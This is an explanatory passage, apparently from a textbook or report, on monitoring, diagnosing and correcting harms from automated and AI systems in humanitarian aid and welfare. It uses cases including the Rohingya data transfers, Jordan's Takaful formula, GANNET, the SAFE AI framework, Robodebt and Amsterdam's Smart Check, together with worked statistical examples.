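Data posed a different danger to Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them and issued identity cards that they needed for aid. Bangladesh then passed refugees' details to Myanmar, the country they had fled, so that Myanmar could decide whom to accept back. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* that Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, with fingerprints and other details.

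Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, most of whom said nobody had told them their data could go to Myanmar. The receipt recorded whether they had agreed, but only in English, which few of them could read. Some learned of the transfer when they found out Myanmar had cleared them for return, and they went into hiding because they feared being sent back.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said that staff had asked each family separately about sharing data with Myanmar, explained the purpose in the family's own language, and told them that refusing would not affect their aid. Twenty-four interviews are too few to establish how many of the hundreds of thousands of refugees misunderstood, but they are enough to show that a ticked box was poor evidence of consent. An independent interviewer could have tested this in the first week by asking 100 newly registered families what they had agreed to.

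The harm did not depend on machine learning. The system could have identified every refugee correctly and still put them at risk, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. A monitor had to track where the data went. Such a transfer ranks high on the severity tests used in human-rights assessment because it cannot be undone once a government has the data.

### Jordan's formula for cash aid

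Jordan's National Aid Fund ranks families for Takaful, a cash programme that the World Bank helps to finance. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported in *Automated Neglect* that the fund estimates each applicant's poverty from 57 indicators, including electricity and water use. Takaful serves Jordanian citizens, but aid agencies use similar formulas for refugees.

These indicators are proxies and can mislead. A poor family may use a lot of electricity because its home is badly insulated and its appliances are old. Owning a recent car can disqualify a family that needs it for work. Applicants saw whether they received money but not the weights behind the decision, so they could not tell an error in their data from a flaw in the formula. The fund had the scores, but because of selective labels it could not see how rejected families were living.

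The World Bank defended targeting as a way to direct limited money to the poorest people. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move towards payments for everyone in broad groups, which would exclude fewer poor families by mistake but cost more or pay each family less. Accounts from rejected families show that the formula can fail. To estimate how often it does, the fund would have to visit a random sample of rejected families and compare the formula's results with those of a simpler rule at the same cost.

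The ranking comes from a weighted formula, not a machine-learning system that keeps adapting to new cases. The formula is easier to inspect, but it can still go out of date when prices rise or families change how they live. An agency that monitors only what it labels "AI" would miss both this formula and the Rohingya register.

### Propaganda in a crisis analysis

GANNET SituationHub, a tool from the non-profit Data Friendly Space, uses a language model to summarise reports about a crisis, drawing on a collection of sources as well as what the model learned in training. After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, GANNET automatically took in material that turned out to be government propaganda. *Beyond the algorithm* (Mahanta and Johnson, 2026), Data Friendly Space's account of the case, explains that the propaganda resembled ordinary crisis reporting and the tool could not tell the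 two apart.

Propaganda went unnoticed in GANNET's analysis until the Myanmar Information Management Unit, which had local knowledge that the tool lacked, flagged it during a manual review. Staff then removed it from the output that aid organisations would use to make decisions. This one success does not show how much propaganda reviewers miss. Data Friendly Space could estimate that by planting 20 known examples in a separate copy of the system and counting how many reviewers catch. If they caught 14, the estimated miss rate would be 30%.

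Mahanta and Johnson also report errors that involved no deception. GANNET cited a document from the UN children's agency, UNICEF, but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon. In the Palestinian territories, it gave one combined account of Gaza and the West Bank. Combining areas can hide how bad conditions are in one of them. For example, if 90% of the 2 million people in one area lack food, compared with 10% of the 3 million in another, the combined figure is 42%, which is wrong for both areas and makes the emergency in the first look less than half as severe. The team reconfigured GANNET to report on each governorate separately.

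Such mistakes can spread if another agency's AI uses the summary, as in the chained systems described earlier. Checking a summary against its original sources is safer than checking it against other summaries, which may repeat the mistake.

### SAFE AI as a working procedure

CDAC Network, an alliance that works on information in crises, and two partners produced SAFE AI, a free framework for humanitarian organisations. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sets out version 1.1, and *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) provides the checklists. Version 1.2 replaced both in August 2026, according to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*. Under version 1.1, an agency that wanted a model to rank displaced families for cash aid would work roughly as follows.

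1. **Set the risk tier.** Internal drafting tools are in tier 1 and tools that shape operational decisions under human oversight are in tier 2. This model directly affects access to aid, so it belongs in tier 3, which has the strictest requirements.
2. **Assess the impact before choosing AI.** The team describes the problem without mentioning AI, asks what a wrong answer would cost and checks whether people agreed to this use of their data.
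3. **Assess it again before building or launching the model.** The team tests it in the languages that families speak, and plans how to shut it down. Families must have had a real influence on the design.
4. **Fix the baseline and name a person in charge.** The agency records the performance it will accept and who has the power to stop the model.
5. **Publish a transparency card.** The card states what the model does, its risks, who is responsible and how to challenge a decision. A front-line worker should be able to share it with a family during an ordinary visit.
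6. **Review the model in use.** A formal review takes place at least every three months, and immediately after events such as a supplier's update or a new wave of displacement.
7. **Record a decision.** The agency continues, adjusts its own practice, sends the problem to the supplier, pauses the model or withdraws it.

Staff log a suspected problem without waiting to confirm it, and tell the person in charge within 24 hours. Protecting people comes before the investigation, so the agency may restore a family's cash while it is still looking for the fault. Under the framework, a long period with no recorded incidents is also a reason to check whether anyone is reporting them.

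The grounds for refusal are unusually strict. An agency should not go ahead if people have no meaningful way to challenge the system, if nobody is clearly accountable, or if the main motive is to save money or please a donor. It should also stop if the model could exclude a group in ways that nobody can detect and correct, or if the system would significantly affect people who cannot opt out and the agency cannot fix that.

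Read literally, that last ground would rule out most automated ranking in a camp, because families there depend on the agency doing the ranking. An agency could meet it by offering a full assessment by a person to anyone who asks, with no delay or loss of aid. If the assessment takes three weeks longer, families that need food will not ask for it. Vinck and Pham similarly argue that no system should determine access to aid unless people can appeal and a person has clear authority to reverse the result.

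### Complaints through existing channels

SAFE AI tells agencies to use the complaint desks, hotlines and community meetings they already run, including shared ones. This is sensible because families, like the people scored in Rotterdam, may not know that a model was involved and so would not use a separate "AI complaints" form.

The existing complaint channel still needs changes. A clerk may record a family's problem as a late payment and close the case once the next payment arrives. If the system automatically adds the model version and score to every complaint about eligibility, an analyst can later find similar cases without the family having to diagnose the cause.

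Complaints also have to reach someone with power over the model. In Myanmar, the UN mission repeatedly reported a post that called a human-rights defender a traitor and drew calls for his death. People shared the post more than 1,000 times, and the mission described the company's response as slow and ineffective. An agency can check its own complaint channel by submitting 50 test complaints in different languages and from different camps, then counting how many reach the person in charge within a week.

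### Evidence that SAFE AI works

The evidence so far concerns how CDAC and its partners developed the framework. They held focus groups with 193 people in Kenya's Kakuma camp and Kalobeyei settlement in December 2024, and consulted aid organisations and technical experts. This is a good reason to think the framework addresses concerns that refugees have, but it does not show that agencies using it cause less harm.

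McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that version 1.1 of their framework has no minimum set of tests for each tier, no performance thresholds suited to humanitarian work and no library of validated cases. Agencies monitor themselves and decide whether to continue, because the independent auditing body that CDAC plans does not yet exist. Cost is another obstacle. The framework cites an industry estimate from May 2025 that one thorough outside review takes about six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000.

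Donors could test the procedure as they introduce it. If 20 country offices adopted it in random order over two years, researchers could compare how quickly early and late adopters found and corrected errors. They would need independent checks in both groups, because better reporting will at first make an office appear to have more errors.

### Running a tool alongside the existing method

Wilton Park's conference report *Risks when humanitarians use AI* (2024) recommends that agencies run a new model in parallel with the existing system. Staff keep making the decisions, and the agency records what the model would have done. The agency can then compare the two without the model's mistakes affecting people.

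Suppose staff and a model each choose 300 of 1,000 families for cash, without seeing each other's choices. Independent visitors then assess every family.

| Who chose the family | Families | In need |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and model | 220 | 200 |
| Staff only | 80 | 40 |
| Model only | 80 | 60 |
| Neither | 620 | 62 |

Of the 300 families that staff chose, 240 were in need, compared with 260 of those the model chose. The agency could have found this difference by visiting only the 160 families that just one method chose, because families chosen by both add equally to both totals. But it would have missed the 62 families in need that neither method chose. To estimate that number, the agency has to visit a random sample of the families that neither method chose.

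Even if the model finds more families in need overall, it may also miss many in a particular group. If 30 of the 40 families in need that only staff chose are headed by women without identity papers, replacing staff would cut off aid to most of a group that the model serves badly. The agency could instead use the model to suggest extra families while staff can still add those it misses.

During a parallel run, staff who see the model's scores will start to follow them, which ruins the comparison. The trial also cannot show how families will react once they know what raises their scores. In a sudden emergency there may be no working method to compare with, and doing the work twice takes staff away from other tasks. Visitors will also find families in need whom the agency has refused, so the agency should set aside money to help them. After launch, the agency can continue the comparison by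 having staff assess a small random sample of families without seeing the scores.

### Collecting less data and still finding unequal treatment

An agency needs to know who belongs to an ethnic group to find out whether a model refuses that group more often, but never recording membership may be the safest way to protect the group. SAFE AI calls for both results by group and as little data as possible, and leaves each team to resolve the conflict. Vinck and Pham call for enforceable legal duties to limit, delete and control access to humanitarian data. Such duties would have helped the Rohingya, but if read strictly, they could also prevent an agency from proving discrimination.

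Sometimes it is enough for an agency to compare refusals by a less sensitive detail, such as district or the language of the interview, though both may reveal ethnicity in a divided country. The agency can also have an independent organisation survey a sample of families, much as a lender that does not record ethnicity could.

A technique called randomised response offers more protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully whether they belong to the group, and on tails they say "yes" whatever the truth. If p is the group's true share, the expected share of "yes" answers is

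0.5 + 0.5p.

If 65% of refused families and 60% of accepted families say "yes", the group makes up about 30% of the refused families and about 20% of the accepted ones. The surveyor can detect the difference without learning any one person's ethnicity.

This method makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 refused families, the typical chance error in the estimate of 30% is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question, so the survey needs about four times as many people for the same precision. The method also protects people only partly. Anyone who says "no" is certainly outside the group if they follow the rules, so a list of those who said "yes" would still narrow a search. The surveyor should therefore record only totals.

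Even totals can be dangerous, because an attacker could learn from a table that most members of a persecuted group live in one part of a camp. Where this risk exists, the agency may have to decide that it cannot safely check for unequal treatment. If so, under SAFE AI's rule on exclusion that nobody can detect, it should not let the model decide who receives aid.

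## Finding the cause of a harm and correcting it

When a statistical alarm or a cluster of complaints suggests harm, the organisation has to find out whether the harm is real, whether its AI system caused it, how to stop it and whom to compensate. Suppose a national welfare agency uses a risk-scoring system in some offices but not in others, and each group of offices serves 50,000 households. In the offices with the system, staff wrongly stopped payments to 7% of households during the year, up from 4%.

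### Confirming the alarm

The agency should first check its data. If it counts a wrongful stop on the day an appeal succeeds, the count will rise suddenly when a tribunal clears a backlog of appeals, even if staff made no more mistakes than before. Counting by the date of the stop avoids this. Duplicate records or a broader definition of "wrongful" can also create a false rise. To rule these out, independent staff can re-examine random samples of files from both years using the same rules.

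In the meantime, the agency can pause anything that is hard to undo, such as debt collection. A family that loses its home may never get it back, which is worse than the delay an unnecessary pause causes the agency.

If the rise is real, the agency can list the possible causes and work out what evidence each would leave.

| Possible cause | What the agency would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A new benefit rule | A similar rise in every office from the date of the rule |
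| Staff cuts | More wrongful stops where posts are vacant, at every risk score |
| Different applicants | Little change among households with similar circumstances |
| A model update | A jump on the date of the update, mostly in cases whose scores it changed |
| Drift | A gradual rise, mostly in the kinds of case that have changed |

The agency can also run last year's version of the model on this year's cases. If the old version flags the same households, the update is probably not the cause. Several causes may act at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

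### Estimating the system's effect

Wrongful stops also rose in the offices without the system, from 4% to 5%. A method called difference-in-differences uses that rise to estimate how much wrongful stops would have risen in the other offices anyway.

| Offices | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| Without the system | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Estimated effect of the system | | | 2 points |

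Two percentage points of 50,000 households is 1,000 wrongful stops a year. A simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the system for 1,500.

The method is reliable only if both sets of offices would have followed the same trend without the system. The agency can't observe this directly, but it can compare their trends in earlier years. If it gave the system to the offices with the fastest-growing workloads, errors there might have risen faster anyway. For example, if the gap between the two sets was already widening by one point a year, about half of the estimated effect may be a continuation of that trend.

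The two-point estimate is also subject to chance error, typically about one point if the agency audited 2,000 files from each set of offices in each year. In that case, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly four points. The uncertainty is greater if there are only a few offices, because one new manager can affect hundreds of cases.

The estimate can be much too low if the offices share data. Suppose the system's flags go into a shared database, as in the earlier example of the city's tax and childcare offices, and staff in offices without the system act on them. Suppose also that wrongful stops would have stayed at 4% everywhere without the system, and that it added three percentage points in its own offices and one in the others. The observed figures and the two-point estimate are the same as before, but the system has caused 2,000 wrongful stops instead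 of 1,000, including 500 in offices that do not use it. To avoid this error, the agency needs comparison offices that cannot see the flags.

A staggered rollout makes the comparison stronger. The agency introduces the system in a few offices at a time, in random order, and compares them with offices still waiting for it. Random order prevents the most enthusiastic or overworked offices from all going first. The comparison ends when the last office starts, so the rollout has to last long enough for harm to appear.

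Analysts must also avoid using offices that adopted the system early as the comparison for those that adopted it later. Suppose the system raises an office's error rate to one point above its original level in the first year of use and three points above it in the second. If a second set of offices starts a year after the first, its rate rises by one point in that year while the first set's rises by two. Subtracting the first set's rise from the second's would suggest that the system reduced errors by one point, although it increased them in both sets.

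After every office has the system, the agency can keep a comparison group by randomly selecting households whose cases staff decide without it. A random audit, by contrast, checks the right answer for cases the system has already scored. If the agency holds out 5% of the 50,000 households, it can compare those 2,500 with 2,500 others. With error rates of 5% and 7%, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 0.7 percentage points, so a two-point effect would usually be clear.

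The held-out households miss any benefit from the system, so the agency should choose a new group from time to time, but keep each group long enough for slow effects to appear. Different caseworkers should handle the two groups, because those who use the system may apply habits learned from it to the cases decided without it.

### Youth employment, where no group is untouched

A welfare agency can keep some offices free of a system for comparison, but no country can do this with generative AI because almost any employer can start using it. Economists therefore compare occupations by their exposure to AI, usually by estimating how many of each occupation's tasks AI could do. Results from three countries in 2026 show how much doubt about cause this method leaves.

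*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would affect everyone in those occupations. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

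The assumption of similar trends is doubtful here. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, so the slowdown began more than six months before generative AI could plausibly have caused it. On this view, employment fell later because employers had already stopped replacing people who left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that trends differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022 and that the gap kept growing until mid-2026.

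Education also makes it harder to identify the cause. In firms with records since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap was 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. If demand for graduates fell for reasons other than AI, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI itself reduced that demand, adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of AI's effect. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

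The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported for the country's central bank in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

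Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026). Employers might hire fewer beginners for these jobs because beginners are hard to train remotely. In the US data, adjusting for remote work alone reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

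Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not can mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt it. If growing firms adopt AI first, their growth can hide the jobs it replaced. If they then win customers from their rivals, jobs may disappear at firms that never used AI, much as the shared database spread harm to offices without the system.

Canadian researchers found less evidence of an effect. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), an analysis for Statistics Canada, found that between November 2022 and December 2025 employment generally grew at similar rates regardless of exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5%, half the rate for those aged 30 to 49, but the differences by exposure were not statistically significant. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused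 a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Yet the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find work than those in less exposed ones, while rates of leaving or losing jobs remained similar.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Suppose a third of workers aged 15 to 29 in exposed jobs are 22 to 25, and only that third has a shortfall, of 19%. The shortfall in the wider group would be about 6%, which a survey could easily miss. A fall in hiring can also take years to show up in total employment if fewer people are leaving their jobs. Mehdi and Frenette add that immigration, trade tensions with the United States and the recovery from the pandemic all affected the same years.

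The US and French figures are good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but they do not show how much of this AI caused. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about employment as a whole, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

### Linking data on use, incidents and impacts

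An occupation's exposure to AI is a poor substitute for knowing who uses AI and for what. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link three kinds of information that different organisations now hold.

| Information | Who usually has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which models organisations build into their products, and how much they use them | Companies that host the models | Volume of use by industry and region |
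| What people do with each application | Application developers | Share of requests that involve screening CVs |
| Incidents and effects on society | Regulators, researchers and the people affected | Complaints, accidents and employment figures |

Suppose use of a language model triples in one region's welfare offices in March, application logs show that staff are using it to summarise disability claims, and wrongful refusals rise in April. An investigator would learn little from any one of these facts, but with all three would have some idea which claims to examine first.

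The proposal also calls for linking the evidence to specific corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population data on medicines with doctors' observations, and can require a new warning or remove a medicine from sale. Stein and colleagues also cite research showing that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, so collecting information may not be enough where a government cannot act on it.

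Governments could begin by asking companies to volunteer usage figures, but the companies with the most to hide may not answer fully. A compulsory survey would avoid this, and the UK's statistics office already has the power to require businesses to answer some surveys. The main objections concern users' privacy, the cost, and commercial secrets such as which industries are adopting AI fastest. Collecting only total use by region and industry would address much of the privacy concern, but would make it harder to trace harm to a particular application.

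Even willing companies may be unable to supply the data. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya observe that the companies that build models may lack data on how the models are used, while application developers may be unable to share the data they have. They also accept that it may be impossible to trace a social effect to one particular model.

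Linked data would show where and when AI use increased, but researchers would still need a fair comparison, because regions that adopt AI quickly may also be richer, younger or growing faster. Governments could provide both by introducing AI into their own services region by region, in random order, and recording its use from the start.

### How the Dutch and Australian schemes continued for years

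Organisations have often ignored evidence of harm they already had. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors and demanded their benefits back. From 2013, a self-learning model helped choose which claims staff would check. For part of that time it treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority later judged unlawful and discriminatory.

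The model was only part of what ruined these families. Under a strict reading of the law, a parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. An investigator who compared only the model's error rates would have found unequal selection but not why selection did so much harm. A fairer model would have selected a different mix of parents, who would then have gone through the same process.

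Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had reported with the tax office's records of their annual income. If the figures differed and the recipient did not provide further evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half. Their $13,000 income averages $500 over the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate that it had overpaid this person by $200 in each of 13 fortnights and demand $2,600, although they owed nothing. The arithmetic is correct, so the software would have passed a test that only checked whether it followed its instructions.

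Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences themselves. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department kept using averaging against other people and did not appeal these decisions, so no higher court examined the method.

The table compares these schemes with Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications.

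| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warnings | Parents at one childcare agency and their lawyer, from 2014 | Government lawyers in 2014; recipients in late 2016 | The city's own bias test, before the pilot |
| Who pressed the case | The national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament | Tribunal members, legal aid lawyers, campaigners and journalists | City staff, and a council that represents welfare recipients |
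| Delay | About five years, until a court abandoned the strict reading of the law in October 2019 | Five years from the legal advice, or three from the public complaints, until November 2019 | Five months from the start of the pilot in June 2023 |
| People affected | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims, and their families | More than 400,000 people | Applicants during a three-month pilot |
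| Remedy | A standard payment of €30,000, debt relief and individual assessment of further losses | Refunds, cancelled debts and court settlements that included compensation | The city withdrew the model |

In both national cases, government officials had also identified the problem. A legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but the memo became public only in 2020. Earlier detection would have helped little unless someone with the power to stop the scheme also had a reason to do so.

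### Why Amsterdam stopped early

Amsterdam had several advantages. It ran Smart Check as a short pilot and had to decide afterwards whether to continue. It tested the model for bias before the pilot and again during it, so staff could see that the results differed from what they expected. The welfare department could still select cases by hand. The Dutch scandal had also made the political risk of an unfair model obvious.

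The potential damage was also smaller. A flag sent an application to an investigator and did not create a debt, so the city had less to undo. Robodebt was a national scheme that the government expected to produce large savings. Stopping it meant giving up those savings and admitting that many past debts were unlawful. Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but a city can copy some of them, such as the fixed end date and the repeated measurements.

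People disagree about whether Amsterdam was right to stop. The case for continuing is that the pilot lasted only three months and at least one fault, the low cut-off, was easy to correct. The manual process the city returned to was also biased, so ending the project may have given up a chance to make the whole process fairer.

The case for stopping is that the first correction, reweighting the data, had worked in tests but not in live use, so the city had little reason to trust the next one. The pilot had also led to more investigations for no clear gain.

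Welfare recipients and their advocates on the city's Participation Council had opposed the project from the start. Making the score fairer does not address the concerns of people who object to scoring the poor at all.

Stopping live use of the model was the better choice given the evidence available in November 2023. But the city could have kept running it in parallel with the manual process, without showing staff the scores. This would also have provided evidence about the manual process, which remained biased after the pilot ended.

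### Choosing a response

An organisation can respond to harm in several ways short of switching the whole system off. Each suits a different kind of fault and can cause harm of its own.

| Response | When it may work | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each case before the decision takes effect | Reviewers have the time, information and authority to disagree | Payments are late; rushed reviewers approve whatever the system suggests |
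| Change the threshold for flagging | The scores rank cases well, but the system flags too many or too few | Errors move to other people |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The harm began with an update | Old faults return; the old version may not fit new rules or forms |
| Suspend the system | The harm is severe and the cause is unknown | A backlog builds up; the replacement may be slower or less fair |
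| Retire it for good | The purpose, legal basis or basic method is wrong | People lose a service they rely on; records needed for appeals may disappear |

Rolling back to an earlier version is often the fastest correction, as when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, but it is possible only if the provider has kept the old version and can still run it. Rollback would not have helped with Robodebt, because its method was faulty from the beginning.

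A threshold change can reduce the total number of wrongful flags and still leave one group relatively worse off. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 households in each of two groups of equal size. The agency raises the threshold, and wrongful flags fall to 20 in the first group and 70 in the second. The total drops from 200 to 90, but the second group's share rises from 50% to 78%. Households in both groups are less likely to be wrongly flagged than before, so the change may still be worth making while the agency investigates why the groups differ.

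Suspension can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the system handles 2,000 applications a week and staff can handle only 1,200 without it, 8,000 families will be waiting after ten weeks. The agency can often avoid this by suspending only one function. For example, the system could still approve straightforward claims while staff make every decision to refuse or stop a payment.

The choice also depends on how much harm the delay would cause. If the system wrongly stops payments to 1,000 households a year, about 500 more will lose their payments during a six-month investigation that leaves it running. The agency should compare that figure with the harm from suspending the system for the same six months, rather than wait until it is certain of the cause.

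### Thresholds and stopping powers set in advance

Once a system is running, the people who decide its future may have promised savings, signed a contract or defended it in public. They can always find a reason to wait for one more month of data. A rule written before launch makes this harder, because they have to explain openly why they are breaking it.

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, sets out a design for such rules, borrowed from control engineering. The organisation turns each value into a measurement with a limit. For equal treatment in a hospital, the limit could be

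|FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ ε,

where FNR₁ and FNR₂ are the shares of sick patients that a system misses in two groups, and ε is the largest acceptable gap. When a measurement crosses its limit, a prearranged response begins, such as more human review or a return to an earlier version. The response should be the smallest that brings the system back within its limits. A governance board approves the limits and can order a rollback or suspension, and a separate officer handles appeals and redress.

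The proposal is theoretical, and its rule of using the smallest sufficient response can be hard to follow just after an alarm, when nobody may know which response is sufficient. If the agency tries extra review for a month, then a new threshold, then a rollback, families could be evicted at each stage. When harm is severe and hard to reverse, it is safer to start with a strong response and relax it as evidence arrives.

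Limits also need to allow for chance. With the agency's audits of 2,000 files, a harmless system would appear to add more than one percentage point to the error rate about one time in seven. Suspending the system whenever the estimate exceeded one point would often interrupt a useful service unnecessarily. The agency could instead conduct a larger audit within a month of any estimate above one point. It would end automatic stops immediately if it confirmed an effect of that size or found a single case of a specified grave harm.

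The power to stop the system should belong to someone who does not depend on its success, such as the head of appeals. That person also needs discretion to act on harms that no limit covers. An error-rate limit would not have detected the harm in Robodebt if the government had defined a correct debt as whatever the averaging formula produced. Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it and require evidence that the fault is gone.

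### Checking that the correction worked

A correction that looks good in a test can fail in use, as Amsterdam's reweighting did, so the agency has to repeat the original comparison on live cases. Suppose it changes the threshold, and wrongful stops fall from 7% to 5.5% in the offices with the system and from 5% to 4.5% in the others over the same period. The correction accounts for a drop of one point, half of the estimated harm. If the agency looked only at the offices with the system, it would attribute the full 1.5-point drop to the correction.

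Organisations also tend to act after an unusually bad period, which is often followed by a better one whatever they do. A comparison group helps to show whether their action caused the improvement. The agency should check related measures too, since it could reduce wrongful stops by leaving difficult applications undecided.

### Finding and compensating people already harmed

Fixing the system does not help the households that have already lost money. In the offices with the system, staff wrongly stopped payments to 3,500 households in the year (7% of 50,000). The system caused an estimated 1,000 of these stops, or 29%, and the other 2,500 would probably have happened anyway. Nobody can tell from the statistics which households lost payments because of the system.

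If the agency compensated only people who could show that the system was more likely than not to blame, it might pay nobody, because the average chance is 29%. Compensating all 3,500 would be fairer, since the agency wrongly stopped payments to every one of them. The estimate of 1,000 is useful for deciding what to do about the system, and perhaps for dividing the bill between the agency and the provider.

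The audits estimate how many households the agency harmed but identify only those in the sample. To find the rest, staff have to re-examine every stopped payment, including those of people who never appealed, starting with households that face eviction or have young children. If flags went into a shared database, staff also have to find and correct the harm at the other offices.

The agency should contact people directly where it can. Australia had records of the debts it had raised by averaging, so it could refund many people without asking them to apply. Dutch parents had to come forward, and many then waited years while officials assessed their individual losses.

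Repaying the missing benefits is not enough if a household also paid late fees, borrowed at high interest or lost its home. Assessing every loss is more accurate than making a standard payment, but it is slow. The agency can make a standard payment first so that money reaches people quickly, then let those who lost more claim more later, as the Dutch government did. It needs enough staff to assess the later claims, and it should not ask people for receipts they had no reason to keep.
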